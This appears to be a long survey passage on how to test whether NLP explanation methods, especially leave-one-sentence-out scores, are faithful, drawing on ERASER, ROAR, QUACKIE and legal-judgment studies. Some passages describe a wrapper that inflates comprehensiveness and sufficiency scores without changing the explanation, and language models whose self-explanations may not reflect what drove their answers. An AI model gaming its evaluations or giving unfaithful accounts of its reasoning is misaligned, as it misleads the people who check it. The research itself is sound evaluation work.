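Removal scores gave better training examples, especially with the larger model. But an extractor trained on similar wording alone reached 66% to 68%, so most of the agreement did not depend on removal scores. The figures also reflect the second model more than the original selections, because a model trained on many imperfect examples can learn to avoid some of their errors.

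On a second Chinese dataset, which has no annotated evidence, He and colleagues retrained their model on only the two highest-scoring sentences of each text. The retrained model answered 63.9% of the test questions correctly when the scores came from the most accurate version of the original model, and 64.5% when they came from a version chosen partly for its sensitivity to a few sentences, with a penalty for accuracy. The difference is small, but it fits the Swiss finding that the best predictor is not necessarily the best source of evidence.

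All these tests depend on someone's opinion of what counts as evidence. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by using a task that itself determines the right sentence. They turned questions from SQuAD 2.0 and related datasets into a classification problem, in which the model predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For a "yes", the evidence is the sentence that contains the answer, which the original datasets already identify. They used only passages that contain the answer and that the model classified correctly, so that wrong predictions could not distort the comparison.

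They checked this choice of evidence by deleting the answer sentence from the SQuAD passages. The average probability of "yes" fell by 0.62 for a classifier built on RoBERTa and by 0.70 for a question-answering model built on ALBERT. When they kept only the answer sentence, it fell by just 0.03 and 0.04. They conclude that the answer sentence is both necessary and sufficient, but their evidence that it is sufficient is stronger. The RoBERTa classifier's probability nearly always changed by either 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that it still predicted "yes" for about 38% of the passages without the answer sentence. It may have used a second clue elsewhere, or it may not have needed the answer to judge that the passage was on the right subject, but in either case the sentence required by the task was not always necessary for the model's prediction.

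The benchmark did not originally include leave-one-sentence-out scores. A companion paper, *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), added a similar method called GUTEK. It removes sentences one at a time, then in pairs and larger groups if any model runs remain. It then fits a linear regression to the results and uses the weights as sentence scores. The table shows the percentage of SQuAD examples in which each method ranked the answer sentence first.

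| Method | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| LIME on words, 10 altered texts | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME on words, 100 altered texts | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradients, summed over each sentence | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| GUTEK, 10 altered texts | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GUTEK, 100 altered texts | 91.4 | 90.5 |

These are by far the highest agreement figures for any removal method discussed so far, and judging by the random row, chance explains little of them. But the task is much easier than explaining a court's decision. The passages average about five sentences, exactly one sentence in each counts as evidence, and the model's answer is always right. Treating that sentence as the evidence is also justified partly by what happens when it is deleted, which may favour a method that works by deletion.

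Ten altered texts are enough to remove each sentence of a five-sentence passage once and try several pairs. The Reddit passages in the same benchmark average almost nine sentences, so ten altered texts are mostly single removals, and GUTEK's results there are the closest to those of a plain leave-one-sentence-out score. With ten altered texts, GUTEK ranked the answer sentence first in 72% of cases for the RoBERTa classifier and 77% for the ALBERT classifier. With 100, which include many combinations of sentences, it did so in 81% and 87%.

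## Does a match with human evidence show that the explanation is faithful?

Researchers often take a close match with human-annotated evidence as a sign that an explanation method works. Their reasoning is roughly that a model that predicts the right label must have used the text that people marked as justifying it, so a faithful explanation would select the same text. By this reasoning, a method is faithful if its selections match the human evidence and unfaithful if they differ.

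Each step of this reasoning can fail. The model may have predicted the wrong label, as in the Indian and Swiss comparisons. Testing only correct predictions avoids this problem, but Jacovi and Goldberg object that a method should explain wrong predictions as well as it explains right ones.

An explanation could match the human evidence and still be unfaithful, even if every faithful explanation matched it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Its explanations can look right, but nothing guarantees that they are connected to the prediction. Similarly, a program that had learned which sentences lawyers mark could closely match their choices without ever running the classifier.

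### How much a match can reveal

Let R again be the set of selected sentences, H the set people marked, and M the set the model relied on. Treating M as a set is a simplification, because reliance comes in degrees. Plausibility is the overlap between R and H, and faithfulness is the overlap between R and M. Researchers can calculate only plausibility, because they don't know which sentences are in M.

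If J is the Jaccard similarity of two sets, then 1 − J is a distance, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. It follows that

J(R, H) + J(M, H) − 1 ≤ J(R, M) ≤ 1 − |J(R, H) − J(M, H)|

Suppose people marked sentences 1 to 4 of a document and the model relied on sentences 3 to 6. The two sets share two of the six sentences, so J(M, H) is 0.33. A perfectly faithful explanation would select sentences 3 to 6 and score only 0.33 against the human evidence, about what the removal method scored against the Indian lawyers' evidence. An explanation that selected sentences 1 to 4 would match the human evidence perfectly but score 0.33 against the sentences the model used.

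A match of 0.33 guarantees some overlap between the explanation and M only if J(M, H) is above 0.67. A low match counts against the method only if the model is known to rely on the human evidence. For example, if J(M, H) were 0.9, a match of 0.33 would mean that faithfulness could be at most 0.43. Both inferences depend on J(M, H), which the argument from agreement assumes to be 1.

A low match with human evidence may mean that the model used other text, that the importance scores don't accurately reflect what the model used, or that the annotators marked the wrong text or too little of it.

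### Right labels from the wrong text

Some models predict well by using patterns that no expert would accept as evidence. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained networks to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were complaints that the court had rejected on procedural grounds, which the dataset counted as "no violation". Almost all of these complaints began with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. They also had lower paragraph numbers, because the other cases had an earlier numbered section that the dataset left out.

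The network used both clues. When the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, macro F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes) fell from 81% to 51%. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction. A faithful explanation of this network would have to highlight paragraph numbers and the word "represented", so it would match an expert's markings poorly.

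Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found a similar gap in reading comprehension. Their model chose the right answer to 66% of multiple-choice questions about a text. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before in 64% of all cases, and in 68% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. A person needs to see the question to answer it, so an explanation that gave the question little weight would look wrong but might describe this model accurately.

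A plausible explanation can also describe reasoning that never took place. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) describes networks that scored 91% to 94% on a legal dataset in which 87.5% of the cases had the same label. One condition for liability was that the act could be imputed to a person. In cases where it could not be imputed, the networks still predicted 87.5% of the time that it could. An explanation that pointed to the facts about imputability would have satisfied a lawyer, even though the networks had largely ignored those facts.

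### Whether people mark the right text

Human annotators also agree less about what counts as evidence than the argument requires. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to mark evidence in the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, separately for each article of the European Convention the applicant invoked. Their word-by-word agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.24 and was no higher than 0.56 in any case. The experts agreed less when the court's database had left out some of the allegations, so part of the disagreement came from incomplete instructions.

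The models' kappa was 0.11 to 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other. The experts reached only 0.24 with each other, so the models' scores are less poor than they look against a standard of 1. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised macro F1 from 75–76% to 80–81%, but their agreement with the experts barely changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be making correct predictions for the wrong reasons. The low agreement could also come from integrated gradients, the method they used to find the important words.

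Xu and colleagues warn that two experts may choose the same passage for different reasons, and the same must be true of a person and a model. An explanation that only partly matches the human evidence can still be convincing. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a legal expert marked all the facts relevant to an allegation but, on review, judged that parts of the selection would have been enough to justify the allegation.

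### Testing the human evidence on the model

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human evidence itself on six datasets. They found that it often did poorly. Four of their examples show why. (They report sufficiency as one minus the drop, but the table gives the drop itself.)

| Text | What people marked | Drop with only the marked text | Drop without the marked text |
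|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about the album *No Way Out*, with the claim that it came out in 1997 | The release date, but not the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
| A comment containing two insults | One of the insults | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| "A man sits on a couch", paired with a sentence saying that he is "laying down" | "sits" and "laying" | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing | 0.029 | 0.000 |

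In the first two examples, the annotators left out some of the evidence. A release date without a title does not show which album it belongs to. In the example with the insults, either insult is enough for the prediction, so deleting only the marked one changes almost nothing. A removal score would therefore rank the marked insult low, although a person would consider it excellent evidence. The mismatch would come from the scoring method, not from a failure of the model to recognise insults.

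In the third example, the two marked words contain the whole contradiction, but the model had not learned to recognise it from those words alone. The fourth comment contains no attack, so the annotators had nothing to mark. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty text, which makes an empty selection look almost perfectly sufficient.

Carton and colleagues correct for such default predictions with a baseline they call the null difference, D = f(x) − f(empty text). It is the most that the model's confidence should fall when text is removed. In the notation used here, their corrected measures are

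normalised sufficiency = 1 − (f(x) − f(H alone)) / D

normalised comprehensiveness = (f(x) − f(x without H)) / D

Both measures are limited to between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In the fourth example, H is empty, so keeping only H gives the same drop as keeping no text. That drop, D, is 0.029, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.029/0.029 = 0. The correction rightly gives the empty selection the lowest possible score, but it is unstable when D is this small, because a tiny change in the output can change the ratio a lot.

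The results also depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four types tested, but on five of the six datasets the human evidence was less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Removing the evidence lowered RoBERTa's confidence more than that of the older models, by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 depending on the dataset. Both sufficiency and this drop in confidence kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off. Two versions of the same model can therefore be about equally accurate but depend on the human evidence to different degrees, which weakens the inference that a model that predicts the correct label used the same evidence as people.

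Newer models differ as well. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared four small language models in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. When the models were given only the human evidence, BERT's confidence in the correct label generally fell, while ModernBERT's generally rose, which suggests that the rest of the text had been interfering with ModernBERT's predictions. They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding text more than the value of the evidence.

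### Deletion scores and a lawyer's judgment

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, applied both standards to the same explanations. They trained a legal version of BERT to predict violations in European Court of Human Rights cases, with an F1 of 0.77, and extracted evidence for its predictions with two methods. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the prediction when kept and damages it when removed. For each document, ISR draws on several attribution methods and keeps the selection whose masking changes the output most.

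One legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases without the surrounding text. The expert judged whether the extracts supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases failing both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

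Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from a lawyer's, despite strong faithfulness scores, but those scores are not clearly strong. ISR's sufficiency is barely above that of a random selection. MaRC scores best on both faithfulness measures, but it searches for selections with the properties those measures test. When the team removed the selected words and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither came first.

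The expert's main complaint was that the extracts were unreadable. In a dispute over a Moscow flat, ISR selected fragments such as "family . 12 . on 15", many of which joined the end of one paragraph to the number and opening words of the next. These fragments could be a faithful explanation if this classifier had learned to use paragraph numbers, as the networks in the 2022 study had. Otherwise, ISR probably misidentified what the model used. The expert would have found the extracts unreadable in either case, so the complaint doesn't show whether the explanation was faithful.

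The failure is also partly due to selecting fragments. Whole sentences would have been easier to understand, and the expert might have liked them more even if they reflected the model's behaviour no better. Leave-one-sentence-out selections therefore have an advantage in plausibility that is unrelated to faithfulness.

### When language models mark their own evidence

Researchers can ask a large language model which words supported its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares these explanations with human evidence. The latest version covers four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The models explained only their correct answers.

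On short English film reviews, kappa between the models and people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it was lowest for abuse of vulnerability (0.12–0.17) and highest for excessive overtime (0.21–0.48), which has more obvious keywords. On claims about climate change, it was 0.12 to 0.24, but kappa between the human annotators averaged only 0.36. Gemma 3 agreed most with people overall, although its average accuracy on the forced labour articles was the lowest of the four models.

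Brandl and Eberle then masked words step by step and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank. The words the models had marked were at least as influential as those people had marked, especially over the first 10% of the text. Two gradient-based methods were worse at finding the most influential words. However, the test favored the marked words, because the researchers masked them in order of their measured effect on the output, but masked the gradient methods' words in the order those methods ranked them. When they masked the models' words in random order, the effect was weaker.

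The gradient methods often highlighted formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. No person would mark this as evidence, but the models need it for their internal processing, so highlighting it may be accurate. Conversely, a language model trained on a great deal of human writing may be able to predict what people would mark without being able to identify what determined its own answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only an ability to generate rationales. It cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

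### What agreement can support

Removal scores are computed without access to human opinion, and Ju and colleagues accept that this gives agreement some value. If a method never sees human annotations but its selections still resemble them, the resemblance may come from the model's own reasoning. A high match supports the claim that the model's output responds to text that people consider important, provided the selections also match people better than chance and simple rules based on length or position do. It does not show that the model used this text for the same reasons as people or that it used nothing else.

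Agreement with human evidence also helps find and repair models that are right for the wrong reasons. Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers and trained their network to ignore the country involved, the length of the text and a list of suspicious words. They compared the paragraphs that integrated gradients ranked highest with those an expert had marked. On the test cases, the overlap rose from 29.7% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for randomly chosen paragraphs, and macro F1 stayed about the same. Agreement improved on all four of their prediction tasks.

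Because the explanation method and the expert's markings stayed the same, the improved agreement probably reflects a change in the model. But the method might also have worked better on the repaired network, so using agreement to detect a change in the model assumes that the method is reasonably faithful and cannot show that it is.

Readable evidence can be useful even if it is not faithful. A lawyer who receives a relevant passage can check whether it supports the decision, regardless of how the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating such usefulness as faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn when to distrust the model, but the highlighting would not reveal anything about its reasoning.

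Developers can also train a model so that its explanations match human evidence. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, did this with hate speech classifiers by training their attention weights on words people had marked. Among their best English models, the one that matched people most closely had a token F1 of 0.68 and a comprehensiveness of 0.41. The one with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.48, had a token F1 of only 0.50. In Portuguese, a single model led on both measures. So closer agreement with people may bring higher comprehensiveness, but it does not have to. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausible AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people even when it is unfaithful or the prediction is wrong.

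A low match on its own shows that people are likely to find the selection unconvincing. Finding out why the match is low takes further tests. Comparing several annotators shows how much of the mismatch could come from the human evidence, and removing suspected shortcuts shows whether the model depends on them. Checking the explanation method is harder because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must use proxies that rest on different assumptions. They can, for example, plant a clue in the training data so that they know in advance which text the model should be using.

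## Can tests that delete text check an explanation made by deleting text?

Agreement with people can't show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers usually test explanations on the model itself, with deletion measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These measures provide an independent test of explanations produced in other ways, such as from a network's attention weights. But a removal score already comes from deleting text, so when the explanation selects a single sentence, the test only repeats the measurement it is supposed to check.

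### What ERASER found

The texts in the ERASER benchmark range from pairs of short sentences to full clinical trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues ranked each text's tokens by attention weight, gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the token's representation) and LIME. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over selections of 1% to 50% of the tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
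|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment change an outcome? | 4,761 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer correct? | 303 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
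| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple choice | 28 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the same six of the seven datasets. Attention agreed best with the human annotations on five of the seven, although on FEVER and MultiRC its comprehensiveness was barely above that of a random ranking. Choosing a method by deletion tests would therefore usually have led to a different choice than choosing by agreement with people.

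The differences on the two datasets with the longest documents are tiny. DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on texts that long, and the simpler network they used instead predicted poorly, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47. When a model makes little use of its input text, deleting parts of that text reveals little about any explanation.

LIME's lead is hard to interpret because LIME and comprehensiveness both depend on the model's outputs for texts with words removed. LIME may have scored well because it found what the model relied on, or because it learned from the same kind of altered text that the test uses. This overlap between method and test is even closer for leave-one-sentence-out scores, which the benchmark did not include.

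### Why the top sentence wins by construction

When an explanation consists of a single sentence i, its comprehensiveness is the removal score s_i. The leave-one-sentence-out method selects the sentence with the largest s_i, so no other method can select a sentence with higher comprehensiveness. This holds for every document and every classifier, including a network with random weights. It requires only that the test and the method use the same class and removal operator, and that the method does not divide its scores by sentence length.

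If researchers compare methods on single sentences and removal scores have the highest comprehensiveness, the result is therefore not evidence about whether those scores are faithful. The size of the lead measures how far the other methods' choices fall short of the largest drop from deleting any one sentence, but it can't show whether that drop reflects what the model relied on when it read the full document.

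A different method automatically scores best on sufficiency. When one sentence is selected, that method is to run the classifier on each sentence by itself, as one of the methods tested on legal document review did. The two top-scoring methods can select different sentences. In the film review from the first section, sentence 2 had a sufficiency of 0.04. If "Great cast." had a probability of 0.94 on its own, its sufficiency would be 0.01, which is better than sentence 2's, even though its removal score is a seventh as large.

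The guarantee for comprehensiveness also lapses once the selection has two or more sentences. For two sentences,

comprehensiveness({i, j}) = s_i + [f(x without i) − f(x without i and j)]

The term in brackets is the removal score of j after i has been deleted, which the leave-one-out procedure never measures. If sentences A, B and C have scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the method selects A and B. But deleting A and C might lower the probability by 0.45 while deleting A and B lowers it by only 0.35, perhaps because A and B make the same point.

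If each sentence contributed separately to the model's log-odds, removal scores would give the best results at every selection length. Deleting the k highest-scoring sentences would lower the log-odds as much as deleting any k sentences could, and keeping only those k would leave the log-odds as high as keeping any k could. The method would have the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and these results would be justified because the scores in such a model equal the contributions. Deletion tests on longer selections can therefore reveal problems with removal scores only when sentences interact. A poor result shows that the separate scores have picked a weak group. A good result is weaker evidence, because the method and the test both assume that the model's response to shortened text shows how it used the full text.

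Researchers have also used leave-one-out scores to judge other methods. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They found little correlation and took this as a sign that attention was unfaithful, but acknowledged that the other measures might be unfaithful too. Madsen, Meade and colleagues, who describe this comparison in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), think this limitation is decisive. Leave-one-out scores would correlate perfectly with themselves, so this kind of comparison can't test them.

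### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer can obtain almost any comprehensiveness score without improving the explanation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper contains a second network, trained to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a text reduced to its explanation, or a text with its explanation removed. For the two kinds of altered text, the network also identifies the label that the explanation was for. If the network detects a complete text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's answer. If it detects an explanation on its own, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in that label, and if it detects a text without its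 explanation, the wrapper reports 0.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.7, and the explanation is the words "like", "acting", "is" and "great".

| Input | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Complete review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Explanation removed ("I this movie. The") | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Explanation alone ("like acting is great.") | 0.8 | 1.0 |
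| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With the wrapper, both scores are the best any explanation could achieve at this level of confidence. The prediction and the highlighted words do not change.

On real data, Hsia and colleagues treated the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. These are the comprehensiveness scores before and after they added the wrapper:

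| Method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The classifiers' F1 scores did not change, but the order of the three methods reversed on film reviews. The wrapper lowered confidence even when the removed tokens were chosen at random. After random tokens were removed from film reviews, the original classifier's average confidence was 94.8%, and the wrapper reduced this to 3%.

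Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks. This follows if competitors can modify the classifier, but less clearly if everyone must explain the same fixed classifier, as in ERASER's comparison of attention, gradients and LIME, because then nobody can add a wrapper. The experiment does confirm that two models can agree on complete documents and still receive very different faithfulness scores.

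A wrapper would affect leave-one-sentence-out scores differently from attention weights. Attention weights are computed from the complete text, so the wrapper would leave them unchanged while raising their comprehensiveness. When only one sentence is selected, comprehensiveness is that sentence's removal score, so inflating one would inflate the other. The same sentence could still rank first, but its score would mislead a user because it would reflect the wrapper's response to a missing sentence. A wrapper might also find a missing sentence harder to detect than missing words, because "I this movie. The" is obviously damaged, while a review with one sentence fewer may look normal. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when the shortened texts look natural, but they did not test removing whole sentences.

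Hsia and colleagues also defeated a proposed remedy called EVAL-X, which evaluates explanations with a separate model. This model is trained on randomly masked texts and their correct labels, so shortened texts resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues tested it on "explanations" that used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. For each film review, they selected the ten tokens most strongly associated with that label in the training data. The EVAL-X model predicted the correct label from these tokens 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews. They had set a fall of 10% as the sign of a bad explanation, so these explanations passed.

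### Removing the text and retraining the model

A classifier's reaction to damaged text matters less if the classifier was trained on damaged text. This is the idea behind ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019 and Madsen and colleagues adapted to language. An explanation method ranks the tokens of every text in the dataset by importance. The researchers mask the top 10%, train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance. They repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those of models trained on randomly masked texts. If the method found important tokens, the new models should perform worse than the models trained on randomly masked texts.

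After retraining, the removal scores and the test result are no longer the same measurement, because they come from different models. The leave-one-out method could therefore lose even when only one sentence is selected.

But a faithful method can also fail this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model might rely only on "great". If researchers mask that word and train a new model, the new model can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well. A poor ROAR result could therefore mean either that the method is unfaithful or that other words in the text carry the same information as the ones it identified.

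Madsen and colleagues deal with this by recalculating the rankings at every step. In their recursive version of ROAR, they mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, apply the explanation method to the new model, and mask the tokens the method now ranks highest. A faithful method should rank "liked" highly as soon as a model begins to depend on it. They checked this on an artificial problem with sixteen features, four of them informative and interchangeable. Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, matched the result of removing the four informative features first.

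They then tested attention and three gradient methods on eight datasets. In the table, 0 means a method did no better than random masking, 100 means its first masking step was as damaging as masking everything, and a negative score means it did worse than random. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order. They did not test attention on RoBERTa because it has many sets of attention weights and no single agreed way to turn them into a ranking.

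| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Health records (diabetes) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
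| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best on every task and model. Integrated gradients scored worse than random on sentence pairs with the LSTM, but highest on the same task with RoBERTa. Attention, which earlier work had dismissed partly because it disagreed with leave-one-out scores, was among the better methods for the LSTM on most datasets. Madsen and colleagues did not test leave-one-out scores, but their results suggest that a good score on one task and model would be weak evidence of a good score on another.

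Madsen and colleagues' test can also leak the correct label. They explain that label to keep the model's errors from affecting the results, but the choice of which words to mask can then reveal it. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones such as "not bad at all", the word becomes a reliable sign of a positive review, and the retrained model may improve. They argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

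The more serious objection is that the test examines different models. Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is no longer the one anybody wanted to explain, and Madsen and colleagues accept that they evaluate a type of model on a task rather than a particular trained copy. Consider the network from the previous section that predicted human rights judgments from paragraph numbers. A faithful explanation would select the numbers. If researchers masked them and retrained, the new network might learn to use the facts of the case and predict just as well, in which case the faithful explanation would fail ordinary ROAR. Recursive ROAR would apply the explanation method again after retraining, but to a network that uses the facts.

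Computation is a smaller obstacle for sentence-level scores. The IMDB training set has 17,212 reviews. If each has ten sentences, scoring them all takes about 190,000 model runs, and the recursive version repeats this after each retraining. That is manageable for a small classifier, but not for most large language models.

### Erasing words by degrees

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original model but delete only part of each token. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and they set some of these numbers, chosen at random, to zero. The token's importance determines how many. For comprehensiveness, a token with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and for sufficiency it keeps about 80%. The test therefore uses the full set of scores and needs no cut-off.

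They compared this "soft" erasure with ordinary deletion by counting how often each metric scored a real explanation better than a random one. They used four datasets and five explanation methods based on attention or gradients.

| Metric | Ordinary deletion | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Soft erasure did better on average, though it did worse for comprehensiveness on MultiRC and for sufficiency on news articles. It is more striking that all four numbers are low. If there were no ties, choosing at random would pick the real explanation half the time, and soft comprehensiveness is only just above that. Ties may partly explain the low numbers, because the metrics treat every rise in confidence after a removal as zero.

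The comparison assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. This is plausible on average, but a faithfulness metric is supposed to help establish it. Soft erasure also assumes that a token with half its numbers set to zero is something like half a token. No real sentence produces such an input, so the model's response to it may be no easier to interpret than its response to a gap.

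The size of the scores matters as well as their order. If a method gives every token a high score, the test erases most of the text, and the method can look comprehensive for that reason alone unless the researchers put all methods on a common scale. Leave-one-sentence-out scores would need such rescaling. In the film review, a test using the raw scores would have to erase 35% of sentence 2, 5% of sentence 1 and −2% of sentence 3, and the last is impossible.

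### Documents with known answers

Researchers can also test an explanation without deleting text, by giving the model documents in which they already know where the evidence should be. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them in groups of ten. A combined document might contain sentences from posts about electronics, the Middle East and religion. If the classifier labels it "Middle East", the evidence should lie in a sentence from a Middle East post. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from an original document with the predicted label.

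They ran this test on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses and on posts from twenty newsgroups, with five kinds of network for each dataset. One family of methods deletes words. The single-word version scores a word by how much the output changes when that word is deleted, and the seven-word version averages the changes over all the seven-word windows that contain it. LIMSSE, a relative of LIME that they introduced, samples 3,000 short substrings of the document and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network without deleting anything. The table gives the percentage of hits for two of the five networks.

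| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 70 | 66 | 22 | 21 |
| Delete one word | 85 | 61 | 54 | 82 |
| Delete seven-word windows | 91 | 70 | 77 | 84 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 91 | 83 | 89 |
| LRP | 91 | 86 | 79 | 89 |

Poerner and colleagues call the results of plain deletion inconsistent. With the convolutional network (CNN) on Yelp, deleting single words did worse than picking a word at random. LIMSSE, which also leaves text out but combines many samples, did best overall. This result is better evidence for a removal-based method than success on a deletion test, because the position of the right answer does not depend on how the model reacts to missing text.

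The seven-word windows beat single words in all ten networks. This is encouraging for sentence-level scores, since sentences are even longer, but Poerner and colleagues did not score whole sentences. A researcher could easily do so by removing each of the ten sentences in turn and checking whether the highest-scoring one came from the right source.

The expected answer is not always right. A positive review can contain neutral or negative sentences, so the test may count a wrong choice as a hit or a correct one as a miss. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores. The test also assumes that an accurate classifier relies mainly on text from the class it predicts, but that text can include shortcuts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs thirteen times in the newsgroup data, eleven of them in electronics posts, so a network probably learns it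 as a sign of electronics. Human annotators would not mark it, but in a spliced document it would usually count as a hit.

In a second test, the same team trained networks to predict whether the next verb in an ordinary sentence would be singular or plural, then checked whether each method ranked the subject of the sentence highest. When the networks predicted correctly, deleting words found the subject in 79% to 81% of cases, and replacing them with blank vectors found it in 85% to 91%. Poerner and colleagues suggest the gap arises because deletion disrupts the grammar more. LIMSSE, the best method on spliced documents, found the subject in only 62% to 67% of cases, because its short substrings often separate the subject from the verb when the two are far apart.

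Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, applied the splicing test to a task where people have little idea what the evidence should look like. They mixed sentences written by people with ones written by ChatGPT and explained the verdicts of three detectors. All the explanation methods altered the input. SHAP and LIME masked tokens, while Anchor used a language model to replace them as it searched for a set of words that was enough to preserve the verdict.

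| Method | Hits on spliced documents | Fall in accuracy after removing ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.5% | 51.2 points |
| LIME | 54.6% | 46.9 points |
| Anchor | 58.9% | 28.3 points |
| SHAP | 69.2% | 50.4 points |

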